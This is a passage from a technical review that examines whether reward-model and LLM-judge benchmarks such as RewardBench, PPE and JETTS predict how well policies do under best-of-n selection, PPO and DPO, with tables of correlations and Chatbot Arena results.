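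*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It compares scorers that reverse the order of the best responses with scorers that reverse the order of the worst. Suppose one scorer reverses the top half of a policy's responses and another reverses the bottom half, and quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each scorer gets a pair wrong only when both responses fall in its reversed half, so both have an accuracy of 75%. The average quality of the responses they select is:

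| Scorer | Best-of-2 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Top half reversed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Bottom half reversed | 0.63 | 0.94 |

With two samples the scorers are equally good, so a benchmark made of random pairs couldn't distinguish them. With 16 samples, the first usually picks a response only slightly better than the average of 0.5, while the second nearly always picks one of the best.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, using the policy's own responses in the test gave a higher correlation for PPO but a lower one for best-of-$n$. For PPO, the correlation was 0.65 with responses from Llama 3 8B, the starting policy, and between 0.53 and 0.60 with responses from three other models. For best-of-$n$, it was 0.64 with Llama 3 8B's responses and between 0.68 and 0.70 with those from the other three models.

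The choice of prompts mattered too, especially for best-of-$n$. Accuracy on maths pairs correlated at 0.61 with the outcome on maths prompts, but accuracy on other kinds of pairs correlated at 0.34 at most. For code, accuracy on code pairs correlated at 0.72 with the outcome on code prompts. It therefore seems sensible to choose a scorer for best-of-$n$ by its score in the relevant domain.

This didn't work for PPO. Accuracy on maths pairs had a correlation of only 0.15 with the outcome on maths prompts, compared with 0.31 for accuracy on safety pairs. PPO trains a single policy on all the prompts together, so what it learns from one kind of prompt can change its answers to another. Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword some of the test prompts. The correlation changed little for best-of-$n$, but for PPO it weakened steadily as the share of reworded prompts grew.

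### Does reward variance predict faster improvement?

Razin and colleagues tested their theory about reward variance on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. Their gold model was ArmoRM, the reward model that led the original RewardBench leaderboard. They used it to relabel UltraFeedback, then trained five proxies on different mixtures of training pairs. The mixtures ranged from only pairs generated by the policy to only pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses other models had written.

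The researchers made a sixth reward model by multiplying the gold model's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This preserved the order of responses to each prompt but left almost no reward variance on that half. They put all the scores on a common scale and trained three policies with RLOO for each reward model.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Rank by gold-score gain |
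|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| None | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Altered gold model | 0.11 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

The last column gives the order after one epoch, which in Razin and colleagues' software covers half of the training prompts. They plot the gains instead of listing them, but only this order fits all the rank correlations they report. The perfectly accurate reward model came fifth of six.

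On UltraFeedback, the early gain in gold score had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. Taken at face value, the negative correlation means that more accurate reward models tended to produce smaller early gains. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The altered gold model accounts for part of this. No developer would build a reward model that ignores half of its prompts, as this one does, and it strongly affects the correlations because there are only six data points. Removing it changes the rank correlation from −0.54 to −0.3 for accuracy on UltraFeedback, from 0.71 to 0.6 for variance, and from 0.2 to 0.6 for accuracy on the policy's own responses.

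Variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses then do equally well, because they put the other five reward models in the same order. The experiment can't show which of the two helped the policy learn, because the reward models that had seen more of the policy's responses were better at both ranking and separating them.

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with the smaller Pythia-1B, and variance predicted the gain less well:

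| Setting | Reward variance | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, with a different gold model | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.73 |

In the third setting, the five trained proxies had nearly equal variance, so that setting was a weak test of variance as a predictor. Overall, the results support using variance together with accuracy more than using variance alone.

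Training on a proxy worked better at first than training on the gold model, but with longer training the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold score at a lower KL divergence. An accurate reward model may therefore be a better choice for a long training run than the results from early in training suggest.

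A proxy can beat the gold model early in training because some of its errors help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that a policy can get stuck on mediocre responses that it already produces often. Suppose a policy produces a response of quality 0.9 only 1% of the time, one of quality 0.7 half the time and one of quality 0.3 the rest of the time. If the policy has a separate parameter for each response, training on true quality at first raises the parameter for the mediocre response about 25 times as fast as the one for the best response. A proxy that wrongly scored the mediocre response low would steer the policy away from it, though pairwise accuracy would count that score as an error.

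### One ranking for every starting policy

Razin and colleagues also tested whether the best reward model depends on the policy. They used each of four public reward models to train six starting policies, again with ArmoRM as the gold reward model. The column headings give each reward model's RewardBench score, and the cells give the gain in gold score, with the largest gain for each policy in bold.

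| Starting policy | GRM built on Llama 3B: 90.9 | GRM built on Gemma 2B: 88.4 | Tülu 8B: 74.5 | RM-Gemma 2B: 65.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
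| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score gave the largest gain for four of the six policies. For Pythia-1B it came third, and for Llama-3.2-1B the Tülu model was clearly better despite scoring 16 points lower on RewardBench. For the last policy, the differences were too small to mean much.

RewardBench was still useful for avoiding a bad choice. The lowest-scoring reward model never gave the largest gain, and it gave the smallest for four policies. It also had the highest reward variance for every policy, so high variance didn't make up for its poor accuracy.

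The Tülu model's results may partly reflect the choice of ArmoRM as the gold model. The Tülu model agreed with ArmoRM on 86% of UltraFeedback pairs, more than any of the others, although two of them scored much higher on RewardBench. A different gold model might have produced a different ranking.

### The "accuracy paradox"

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train T5 models, which are small by current standards, to give long answers to factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied the accuracy of these reward models by stopping their training at different points, and scored the resulting policies with three other reward models.

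For all three qualities and all three sizes of T5, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models cause overfitting, and that moderately accurate ones give more suitable and often more varied rewards. But for factuality, the reward model that produced the best policy gave less varied rewards than the most accurate one, so reward variance doesn't explain all of their results.

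The evidence for a paradox is weak, mainly because the models that scored the policies were hardly better than the ones being tested:

| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the model that scored the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

Such experiments treat a gold model's judgments as correct by definition, but these three models were imperfect substitutes for human labels. Where they disagreed with the most accurate training reward model, either could have been right.

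The accuracies are also hard to interpret. They measure how often a reward model classified a piece of text correctly rather than how often it ranked two responses correctly. None of the factuality reward models scored below 64%, including one trained for only two steps. A model learns almost nothing in two steps, so an uneven mix of labels probably accounts for most of that score.

Chance could also produce this pattern. Chen and colleagues list only one random seed and picked the best results from many combinations of reward model and training length. If ten reward models were equally good for training, the most accurate would come first only one time in ten, and the winner would usually rank somewhere in the middle on accuracy. Their results are a reason not to assume that the most accurate reward model is best, but they don't establish that moderate accuracy is better.

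### Equal in best-of-n, different under PPO

Reward models can look equally good in best-of-$n$ and still behave differently in RL. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, found an example while studying preferences on which annotators disagree. They trained three standard kinds of reward model on the same 8,000 or so comparisons:

- a Bradley-Terry model trained on the share of annotators who preferred each response
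- a Bradley-Terry model trained only on the majority's choice
- a Gaussian model, which predicts an average score and a level of uncertainty for each response

The researchers used each proxy reward model to select responses from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and to train that model with PPO. UltraRM-13b, a larger public reward model, served as the gold model for scoring, but it hadn't labelled the proxies' training data.

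| Reward model | RewardBench | Human preferences in PPE | Under PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | held up better |
| Trained on majority choices | 75.9% | 57.1% | quickly got worse |
| Gaussian | 73.2% | 57.7% | quickly got worse |

All three reward models performed similarly in best-of-$n$. The one with the lowest RewardBench score did best under PPO. PPE had ranked it first, but by only about two points, and three models are too few to show that PPE predicts PPO results better than RewardBench does.

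The size of the score gaps may explain the difference. Training on majority choices counts a narrow vote the same as a unanimous one, and Fang and colleagues found that it produced wider gaps than training on vote shares. Best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, but PPO pushes the policy harder when the gaps are wide. The Gaussian model's gaps also have no fixed size, because doubling all its average scores and standard deviations leaves its predicted preferences unchanged.

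Fang and colleagues' own method adds rough labels, from another reward model or a DeepSeek judge, that mark each response as good, normal or bad. The versions using these labels scored between 78% and 82% on RewardBench, beat the three standard models in best-of-$n$ and remained stable under PPO. RewardBench scores thus correctly separated the new method from the standard models, but wrongly predicted which standard model would hold up best in training.

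## Best-of-n tests on fixed sets of responses

Grading responses against the answer key to a maths test avoids the risk that a gold reward model shares the scorer's mistakes. Researchers can do this without training a policy for every scorer. They sample several responses to each prompt, grade them all once, and see which response each scorer rates highest. To test another scorer, they only need to run it on the existing responses. However, this method doesn't show what new responses a policy would write if it were trained on the scores.

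### 113 reward models, the same 16 responses

Malik and colleagues ran the largest of these tests to check RewardBench 2. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model trained to follow instructions by imitation, without preference training. The prompts came from seven benchmarks: GSM8K and MATH (maths), HumanEval+ (programming), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), PopQA (factual questions), IFEval (precise instructions) and AlpacaEval 2 (chat). Each reward model's result was the mark Tulu would have got by always giving the response that the reward model scored highest.

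Across 113 reward models, the average score on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average result on the seven tests. The factuality domain was the best single predictor, and the maths domain predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ well. The focus and ties domains were weaker predictors, unsurprisingly, since none of the seven tests directly measures those skills. Results on IFEval and PopQA were harder to predict, but those tests had less in common with the others.

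The choice of a weaker policy probably strengthened the correlation. The researchers also tried stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but more of these models' 16 responses were correct, so the reward models had fewer incorrect ones to reject. Results on the different tests then stopped correlating even with each other. Using a weaker policy is a sensible way to get a clear signal, but the benchmark is likely to be less informative for a developer with a strong policy.

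The range of reward models matters too. Malik and colleagues list individual results for 17 of them, including the three trained on flipped labels. Across all 17, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 works out at 0.92. Without those three, it drops to 0.66. The same 14 remaining models also have published scores on other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 across 14 reward models |
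|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 0.88 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.85 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.66 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 |

With so few models, the true value behind the 0.66 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, so the table doesn't reliably rank the benchmarks. RM-Bench also shares prompts with three of the seven tests (AlpacaEval, MATH and HumanEval). But the table shows that 0.87 is too high an estimate for someone choosing between reasonably good reward models.

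A reward model with a lower average score on RewardBench 2 can select better responses. Two of the 14 reward models, trained only on Skywork's preference data, scored about 66% on the benchmark, but the responses they selected averaged 49.2 and 50.0 on the seven tests. A reward model trained on Tulu's preference data scored 60% on the benchmark, and its selections averaged 53.6. Skywork's data mainly raised scores for focus and safety, while Tulu's data led to better scores for factuality, the domain that best predicted the quality of the selected responses.

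### RMB and the trouble with mixed candidates

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller check of their benchmark, *RMB*, which has over 18,000 response pairs, as well as lists in which a scorer has to put one good response above every worse one. They had scalar reward models choose among five responses to prompts from MixEval-Hard (questions with known answers), Arena-Hard (difficult requests) and AdvBench (attempts to get harmful answers). In one version of the test, the same model wrote all five responses, and in the other, five different models wrote one each.

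RMB's ranking of the reward models correlated positively with their results in best-of-n selection. The lists generally predicted these results better than the pairs did. RewardBench predicted them poorly, which is consistent with the 0.43 above.

This is fairly weak evidence, because RMB's leaderboard contains only eight scalar reward models. With so few, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance. GPT-4 Turbo also supplied RMB's labels, and Arena-Hard normally uses a GPT-4 judge, so part of the correlation may reflect preferences the two models share. RMB left judges out of the validation over concerns about compounding the biases of AI feedback.

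They also avoided mixing responses from large models, because the reward models tended to favour one model's responses. A preference for one model's style can help in a mixed set, but not when all the candidates come from one policy.

### Judges choosing among one model's responses

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on candidate responses from one model at a time. Its benchmark, JETTS, covers ten judges (7 to 70 billion parameters), eight policies, and eight tests of maths, code and instruction following.

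In the main task, reranking, the judge chooses among ten responses. Nine are random samples and one is the greedy response, which the policy produces by always taking the most probable next token. A developer can get the greedy response without any judge, so the researchers measured the improvement over it:

$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{perfect}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}$$

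Here $p$ is the average performance of the greedy response, the judge's choice, or a perfect choice. If the greedy response is right 60% of the time, the judge's choice 62%, and a perfect choice 80%, then $h$ is 0.1. A negative $h$ means the judge's choice performs worse on average than the greedy response.

| Scorer | Reranking | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 |
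| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| Best scalar reward model | 0.113 | not tested |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 | 0.015 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 |

RewardBench scores broadly agreed with JETTS results but overstated the quality of small judges. The two Skywork judges differ by about 4 points on RewardBench, yet the larger one is more than four times as helpful in reranking. Zhou, Xu and colleagues think the style differences in RewardBench's mixed pairs are part of the reason.

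Even the best judges captured less than a fifth of the possible improvement over the greedy response. Most judges improved instruction following, fewer improved maths, and none reliably improved code. In maths, a judge with about a tenth of the policy's parameters usually gave worse results than the greedy response. No judge consistently beat a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer among the samples. A high benchmark score doesn't show whether a majority vote would do better than the judge.

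In beam search, the judge rates the policy's ten partial solutions and keeps the best five, and the policy continues each of those in two ways. Judges that were good at reranking were usually good at this too. But a process reward model with only 7 billion parameters, trained to score individual steps, reached 0.195 and beat every judge.

Refinement uses the judge's written comments instead of its choice. The judge criticises a response and the policy revises it, up to nine times. No judge's comments led to better results than both the greedy response and reranking. Many comments dealt with style, and some led the policy to change a correct answer into a wrong one. Benchmarks that only record which response a judge prefers can't detect this problem.

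### A correlation of 0.47 and a fifth of the gain

Landesberg tested a much stronger judge, GPT-5, on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. For each prompt, GPT-5 rated four responses on a scale from 0 to 100. Three came from Llama 3.3 70B, one of them with a different system prompt, and the fourth came from a 405B Llama model. Each response also had a stored quality label between 0 and 1, which the study treats as its true quality.

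Across all the responses, GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels. Landesberg also calculated the recovery rate, which is similar to $h$ but measures improvement over a random choice instead of the greedy response. GPT-5 recovered only 21% of the gain from perfect selection. It picked the best of four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

The overall correlation was misleading because it mixes agreement about prompts with agreement about responses to the same prompt. Here is a made-up case with two prompts:

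| Prompt | Response | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy | B | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Hard | C | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Hard | D | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The correlation over all four rows is 0.85, because the judge correctly gives higher scores on the easy prompt. But it scores B above A and D above C, so it picks the worse response for both prompts. If you subtract each prompt's averages from its scores and qualities, the correlation becomes −1.

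For GPT-5, this within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in its ratings and 81% of the variance in the labels. These figures are enough to split the overall correlation of 0.47 into two parts. Differences between responses to the same prompt contribute

$$0.27 \times \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \approx 0.06$$

and the other 0.41 comes from agreement about prompts, which has no effect on best-of-n.

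Agreement about which prompts have better responses does matter when filtering training data across prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) took 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each and kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores across all prompts. Responses selected using the original scores of six reward models had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score left every best-of-n choice unchanged but lowered the average helpfulness of the selected data by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

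Ties made GPT-5's selections worse. It used only about 20 different ratings and gave equal ratings to 67% of pairs, though only 16% had equal labels. On nearly every prompt, at least two responses shared the top rating, so the choice between them was random. In a test on 500 prompts, averaging five ratings of each response cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top rating from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

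Landesberg also tried five other judges on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation for every judge, as the model of independent normal noise predicts. GPT-5's recovery was 21% instead of the predicted 27%, possibly because of ties.

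The JETTS results look better on this scale. Random selection scores −0.193 there, so Skywork-Critic 70B recovers roughly $(0.177 + 0.193)/(1 + 0.193)$, or 31%, of the gap between random and perfect selection. The best scalar reward model recovers about 26%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with GPT-5, but in both studies a respectable scorer achieved less than half of the possible gain.

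### Does comparing responses directly help?

A judge that gives two responses the same rating may still choose one over the other when comparing them directly. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs. When GPT-5 rated the responses separately, 60% of pairs tied and recovery was 21%. Direct comparison reduced ties to 4% and raised recovery to 61%. Among pairs with tied ratings but different labels, GPT-5 chose the better response in 78.5% of direct comparisons.

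The 61% is higher than a developer should expect from best-of-4, for two reasons. Choosing between two responses is easier than choosing among four. Also, 500 of the pairs (7%) matched a normal response with a deliberately unhelpful one. Recovery adds up gains in quality, so pairs with a very large gap count for much more than their number suggests. The comparison between the two methods is still fair, because both were tested on the same pairs, and direct comparison did better.

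The evidence that direct comparison helps in best-of-4 is mixed. Adding up the available comparisons on 3,741 prompts raised recovery from 21% to 51%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons that four responses require. When Landesberg ran all six, direct comparison lowered recovery from 26% to 12% with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 80% to 69% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts, and used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5's 80% with separate ratings is also far above its 21% in the main study, so results from so few prompts deserve little weight.

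In JETTS, by contrast, direct comparison beat separate ratings on seven of the eight tests. Several of those judges had been fine-tuned specifically to compare pairs, and they rated responses very leniently. Some gave all ten responses the same high mark. Whether comparisons are worth the compute seems to depend on the judge, so a benchmark score from one format may not apply to the other.

### Better selection with a lower benchmark score

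In the studies so far, models with higher benchmark scores were mostly better at selecting responses. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, found a case where the two measures moved in opposite directions. They built reward models for text about images by adding a small scoring layer to Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, and training only that layer. It learned to prefer a real caption to an altered copy, such as one that changed a red fence to a blue one.

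They then trained a new version on the policy's own responses. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt, used automatic checks to separate good from bad, and made 3,462 training pairs. For captions, the check was CHAIR, which looks for objects that the caption mentions but the image doesn't contain. The table gives the average results of choosing among 16 captions, over two sets of images and two policies:

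| How the caption was chosen | Captions mentioning an absent object | Scorer's accuracy on VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy response, no scorer | 37% | |
| 8B reward model trained on altered captions | 40% | 68.2% |
| 2B reward model trained on the policy's responses | 32% | 61.5% |
| Perfect selection | 8% | |

The reward model with the lower score on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for judging text about images, was clearly better at choosing captions. Another version was trained without pairs from one of the two image sets, and the captions it chose for that set still beat the greedy response by 4.1 points.

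A further test suggests why training on altered captions worked poorly. Li, Fan and colleagues mixed the policy's real captions with copies that each had one added error. Every scorer ranked the original above its altered copy at least 93% of the time, yet the reward models trained on altered captions couldn't find the most truthful of the 16 real ones. Spotting an added error in otherwise identical text is apparently a different skill from comparing captions that each have their own mistakes. Malik and colleagues had also found that reward models caught inserted factual errors more easily than natural ones.

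CHAIR provided both the training labels and the final measure, so the captions named fewer absent objects but weren't necessarily better in other ways. About 70% of the training pairs came from question answering, where the new reward model was no better at selecting responses than the old 8B one. The new model closed only about 17% of the gap between greedy and perfect captions. Its VL-RewardBench score dropped partly because the new training pairs didn't cover some of the benchmark's question types.

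The better reward model also depended on the policy. On 500 difficult questions about images, two reward models trained on altered captions picked from 16 answers per question. The 8B reward model, which has the higher VL-RewardBench score, picked a correct answer more often than the other when the smaller policy wrote the answers (76.2% against 74.2%), but less often when the larger policy wrote them (74.0% against 77.6%).

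### Why some correlations are high and others low

The 0.87 from RewardBench 2 measures whether, across 113 reward models, those with higher scores select better responses. The 0.47 from Chatbot Arena measures how closely one judge's ratings follow the labels, and a low value there is compatible with a high value of the first kind. In Landesberg's table of five judges, overall correlation and recovery rank the judges in the same order, so the correlation was a good guide to which judge to use, even though it was a bad guide to how much that judge would help.

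RewardBench 2 also only compares responses to the same prompt, so agreement about prompts can't affect its result. The main uncertainty is how much its 0.87 correlation depends on the range of scorers. The multimodal study compared a few similar reward models, and their benchmark rank didn't predict how well they selected responses. It also cites a correlation above 0.9 between VL-RewardBench and best-of-n accuracy for a broader set of judges. Both findings fit the pattern in the RewardBench 2 data, where removing three very bad reward models reduced the correlation from 0.92 to 0.66.

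The results also depend on the candidate responses. When Landesberg added one deliberately bad response to each Chatbot Arena prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation as a judge rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%. In another check, separate ratings recovered 87% of the possible gain on 300 RewardBench 2 prompts but 32% on 512 maths prompts from PPE. Recovery was just 2% in a pilot with four responses from a single policy, though it had only 24 prompts. Scorers thus tend to look more useful when the wrong responses are easy to recognise, and a policy's own samples are often harder to tell apart.

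A benchmark can still rank scorers when its candidates come from several models. Most domains of RewardBench 2 mix models, and it still predicted selection among Tulu's samples. But mixing models makes a benchmark's absolute scores a poor forecast of the gain from best-of-n selection. Li, Fan and colleagues therefore advise developers to test reward models on samples from their own policy. Comparing close scorers this way takes a fair number of prompts. If two scorers' choices differ in correctness on 20% of prompts, detecting a three-point difference between them with reasonable confidence takes about 900 prompts.

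## DPO with nine reward models, judged by Chatbot Arena users

Frick and colleagues tested whether scores on their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), predict which policies real users prefer. They trained nine policies that differed only in which reward model had labelled the training pairs, then let visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on the policies' answers. Best-of-n tests are less expensive, but they don't change the policy, and most use an answer key or a model to judge the answers.

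### What PPE measures

One part of PPE consists of 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes, each comparing two answers to a visitor's own prompt. The answers come from 20 popular models. Frick and colleagues favoured models that had already had preference training, because those are harder to tell apart. A little over half of the prompts are in English, and the rest cover more than 120 other languages.

No judge or reward model predicts these votes very accurately. A group of judges voting together agreed with Chatbot Arena users 68.6% of the time, and the best reward model agreed 66.6% of the time. A rule that always prefers the longer answer scores 59.8%, which is better than three of the nine reward models in the trial.

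Disagreement among visitors lowers the reward models' scores and narrows the gaps between them. If each visitor sides with the majority 80% of the time, a reward model that agrees with 66.6% of individual votes would agree with the majority about 78% of the time, and one that agrees with 56.6% of votes would agree with the majority about 61% of the time. The ten-point gap on the benchmark would then correspond to a 17-point gap in agreement with the majority.

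The other part of PPE uses questions with checkable answers from MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (precise instructions). Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, answered each question 32 times. Frick and colleagues removed questions that a model nearly always got right or wrong, which left 2,555 prompts with 81,760 responses. All 32 responses to a prompt come from the same model, and any mistakes in them are ones the model made naturally.

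The reward models did especially poorly on programming. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored the working program higher in only 44% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. Several reward models also selected worse programs as the number of candidates grew.

### Nine sets of labels for the same responses

Frick and colleagues picked nine popular, general-purpose reward models that did well on RewardBench, reasoning that these would be the hardest to tell apart. The starting policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences. It answered 8,000 prompts (7,000 from Chatbot Arena, 500 from MMLU-Pro and 500 from MATH) 16 times each, at varying levels of randomness to make the answers differ more.

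Frick and colleagues had all nine reward models score the same 128,000 responses. For each prompt, they paired each reward model's top-ranked response with one from a random position in its ranking, using the same position for all nine. If that position was nine, each reward model's ninth-ranked response became the rejected one.

They then ran DPO nine times with identical settings. DPO uses only the labels, so differences in the scale of the scores couldn't affect the comparison.

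The nine policies were on Chatbot Arena from 10 to 16 September 2024, along with three unmodified Llama models. The votes were blind. An estimated 6,120 people cast 12,190 votes, about 2,000 for each model.

### What the voters preferred

The Arena score comes from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the votes. On its usual scale, a policy with a 38-point lead over another would win about 55% of the time. The last two columns give each reward model's accuracy on the two parts of PPE.

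| Policy | Arena score | 95% interval | Accuracy on human votes | Accuracy on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, unmodified | 1228 | 1218–1238 | | |
| Trained with Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 66.6% | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 64.6% | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 62.1% | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 59.1% | 64% |
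| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 60.6% | 61% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the starting policy** | **1178** | **1168–1187** | | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 62.4% | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56.6% | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 61.0% | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 59.3% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, unmodified | 1152 | 1143–1162 | | |

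The choice of reward model clearly mattered. The best policy gained 38 points over the starting policy, more than the 26-point gap between Meta's Llama 3 8B and its successor. It came within 12 points of a model almost nine times its size. The top four policies have intervals entirely above the starting policy's.

Four policies scored below the starting policy, but by six points at most, and their intervals overlap almost completely with the starting policy's. Training on those four reward models' labels therefore probably didn't help, but the votes don't show that it did harm. The rankings within the top four and within the bottom four are also uncertain.

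Bigger reward models weren't reliably better. Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy, and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter model beat the 20-billion-parameter version by 31 points.

### Which scores predicted the votes

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of a policy's Arena score, ahead of the measures based on checkable answers. How well a reward model ranked the 20 chat models barely predicted that score. Skywork's Gemma model put those 20 models in nearly the same order as people did, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, and its policy did no better than the starting one. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the team's shorter account of the work, suggests that accuracy may be suited to choosing a scorer for training, and rank correlation to choosing one for comparing models.

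Frick and colleagues report a 77% correlation between PPE and the Arena scores. In their published results, the correlation is 0.71 for accuracy on all the human votes and 0.79 for accuracy on coding prompts alone, so the 77% seems to be for one particular metric or type of prompt.

This matters because they calculated more than 70 correlations, all on the same nine policies. If 70 independent metrics had nothing to do with policy quality, the best of them would still typically show a correlation of about 0.75 by chance. The real metrics overlap a lot, so they are equivalent to fewer than 70 independent ones, and most people would have picked accuracy beforehand. The 0.71 is therefore a safer figure to quote, though with nine policies it's still rough.

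Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories also predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues put accuracy in six categories, such as hard prompts, coding and maths, on a common scale. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave most weight to the categories where each reward model did worst. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weakness in the reward model during training. That explanation fits online RL better than this trial, because DPO doesn't use the reward model to score new responses during training. A simpler explanation is that a reward model that is bad at coding produces bad labels for the coding prompts.

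### The negative correlation with RewardBench

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with how much voters liked the resulting policies. For example, *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) lists RewardBench scores of 92.5 for Skywork's Llama model and 87.6 for InternLM2-7B-Reward, but the policy trained with the InternLM2 model scored 28 points higher on Chatbot Arena than the one trained with Skywork's Llama model. A developer who chose Skywork's Gemma model, which topped RewardBench in October 2024, would have ended up with a policy no better than the one they started with.

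Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, RewardBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on PPE's human votes, so a high RewardBench score is not a bad sign in general. Those 17 include three deliberately bad models, whereas Frick and colleagues took theirs from near the top of the leaderboard, where scores differ much less.

The way the nine reward models were chosen may also have pushed the correlation below zero. Models with the highest RewardBench scores could be included on their scores alone, but a model with a middling score needed something else in its favour, such as popularity, and popular reward models may be popular because they work well.

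Contamination is another possible cause. Liu and colleagues, who built the two Skywork models, write that developers of several other top-ranking reward models also used contaminated datasets. But removing the prompts that overlapped with RewardBench didn't lower the Skywork models' scores, so contamination doesn't explain much in their case. The skills RewardBench tests may differ from what Arena visitors care about, since much of the benchmark concerns refusals, code and maths.

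### Two reward models account for most of the correlation

The two best policies came from the two Athene reward models, which some of PPE's creators also built. The model card for the larger one, Nexusflow's *Llama3-Athene-RM-70B*, lists Evan Frick, Tianle Li, Jiantao Jiao and Banghua Zhu among the model's developers. These four also wrote the PPE paper, with five coauthors.

This can't have influenced the votes directly, because visitors didn't know which policy they were voting for. Athene-RM-70B was also the best of the nine on the questions with checkable answers, where the creators' taste matters little. The more serious problem is that without these two models, the correlation between accuracy on human votes and Arena score falls from 0.71 to 0.28.

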